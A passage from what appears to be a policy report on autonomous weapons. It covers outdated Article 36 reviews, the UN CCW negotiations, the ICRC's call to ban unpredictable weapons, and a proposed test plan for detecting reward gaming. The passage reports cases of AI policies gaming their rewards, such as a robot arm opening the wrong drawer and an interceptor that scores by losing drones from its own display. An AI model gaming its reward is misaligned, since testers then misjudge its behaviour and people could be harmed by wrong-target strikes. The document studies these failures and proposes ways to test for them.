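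Weapons reviews can also become outdated. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) discusses how to improve them when battlefield technology is changing fast. If engineers retrain a policy every week, a review of the original version gives little evidence of how the current one behaves. A lawyer could approve limits on acceptable behaviour instead of one version of the software, but someone would still have to test each version against those limits. Article 36 also doesn't require states to publish their reviews, so outsiders may never learn what evidence the lawyers considered.

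### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members. Its decisions require consensus, so any one country can block them.

In 2023 the convention's members asked a group of government experts to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). A 2025 General Assembly resolution supported by 156 states urged the experts to finish the text "with a view to future negotiation", according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2025). The group's chair told a preparatory meeting that it had adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. By then, over 70 states, 66 of them members of the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

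The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a commitment to binding rules. Members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook but failed to get agreement. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement but conceded that people could see it less favorably. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

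*‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations, while activists quoted by ABC News blamed both Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

At a meeting before the March 2026 session, some participants complained that the draft no longer contained previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. This omission may be more relevant to reward gaming than anything still in the draft. One delegation wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems outright.

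### Would a ban on unpredictable weapons help?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has argued since 2021 that states should ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It reasons that soldiers can't obey the laws of war if they don't know what a weapon will strike. In August 2026 it published a working paper on what a binding treaty should contain (ICRC (2026)). The ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the Security Council three days after the Geneva conference that no weapon should put fighting beyond human control (Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*).

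The American position relies on human judgment, existing law and testing. Scharre describes the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" as a centrepiece of US arguments at the UN. In War on the Rocks, a former Pentagon official whose office rewrote Directive 3000.09 argues that the war in Ukraine shows why militaries need autonomous weapons, since jamming can cut the link to a remotely piloted drone. The official also complains that campaigners misread the original directive as a sign that the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots.

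Human Rights Watch replies that policy alone is a weak safeguard. It sees the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's limits as a clear sign that the department is unlikely to maintain meaningful ones. Opponents of new rules can answer that a ban would be hard to apply because international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

The robot experiments suggest another problem with a ban based on predictability. In *CRITICHACK*, the policies trained with Robometer all opened the wrong drawer about equally often on the physical arm. The failure might have seemed unpredictable before anyone counted, but its rate turned out to be fairly predictable and still unacceptable. A ban on unpredictable weapons could therefore stop a military from fielding an untested policy, but a separate rule would be needed for one that reliably hits the wrong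 target.

The defence ministries' case also has a gap. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects targets without further human input, so operators must exercise much of their judgment before launch and rely on what testing has revealed about the weapon. If the tests missed reward gaming, even a conscientious operator would be mistaken about how the weapon behaves.

### A test plan for reward gaming

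No public military standard appears to set out a test for reward gaming, but the experiments with robots suggest what one would need.

Testers first need to measure the outcome without using the reward or the sensors used to calculate it. For the interceptor that loses drones from its own display, a separate radar on the test range could show what happened to them. Luo and colleagues used drawer positions as this kind of independent measurement. Testers should also measure problems that the reward may leave out, such as near collisions or wasted missiles.

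Testers should then compute the training reward for the same trials and first examine those that scored well but ended badly. To do this, they need the reward function, any reward model and the exact version of the policy. A Department of Defense directive requires technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit. This requirement arguably covers the reward, though the directive does not name it.

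Some scenarios have to be run outside the training simulator. A second simulator built by another team probably won't contain all the same mistakes. But both may model a missile or sensor poorly in the same way, so some trials should use real equipment. The scenarios should include decoys, civilian vehicles, lost radio links and operators who refuse permission to fire. Running each scenario in the training simulator too would show whether the policy does well only there.

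Wrong-target failures need their own count. Suppose testers run 1,000 trials before and after retraining:

| Result | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Right target hit | 700 | 850 |
| Wrong target hit | 20 | 60 |
| Nothing hit | 280 | 90 |

Total failures fall from 300 to 150, but wrong-target hits triple. If the sole requirement were a failure rate below 20%, only the more dangerous version would pass.

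To show with 95% confidence that the wrong-target rate is below 1%, testers need 299 trials in a row without such a failure. For a rate below 0.1%, they need 2,995. The trials must also include plausible wrong targets. If only one scenario in ten contains one, the weapon has only about 30 chances to fail in 299 trials. Even if it never fails, the wrong-target rate in those situations could still be as high as 9.5%.

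After engineers retrain a policy, testers should repeat the wrong-target trials as well as the checks on safety features. They should also keep some scenarios secret so that engineers can't tune the reward to the tests.

Hundreds of live trials for every new version would be impractical for a team like the one behind the X-62A, which updated its software overnight. Most retests would have to be done in simulation, and the rest on real equipment. Two checks that take fewer resources could help choose which versions to test live. One is the *CRITICHACK* comparison of average scores before training. The other is the test from the 880-agent study that turns off a policy's safety filter in simulation.

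The table compares these elements with the 2023 directive.

| Element of the test plan | Requirement in Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|
| Outcome measured independently of the reward | None stated |
| Scenarios outside the training simulation | Realistic operational tests against adaptive adversaries |
| Separate count of wrong-target failures | Risk of unintended engagements must be acceptably low, but no separate count specified |
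| Full retest after retraining | Appropriate tests of any change, aimed mainly at critical safety features |
| Access to the reward function | Auditable technology and data sources, with no mention of rewards |

The directive leaves detailed methods to other Pentagon offices, including its chief AI office, which must issue guidance on testing AI in weapons. A programme may therefore face stricter requirements than those in the table. The department could add the missing elements during the annual reviews ordered in June 2026, without needing a treaty or a new definition of autonomy.
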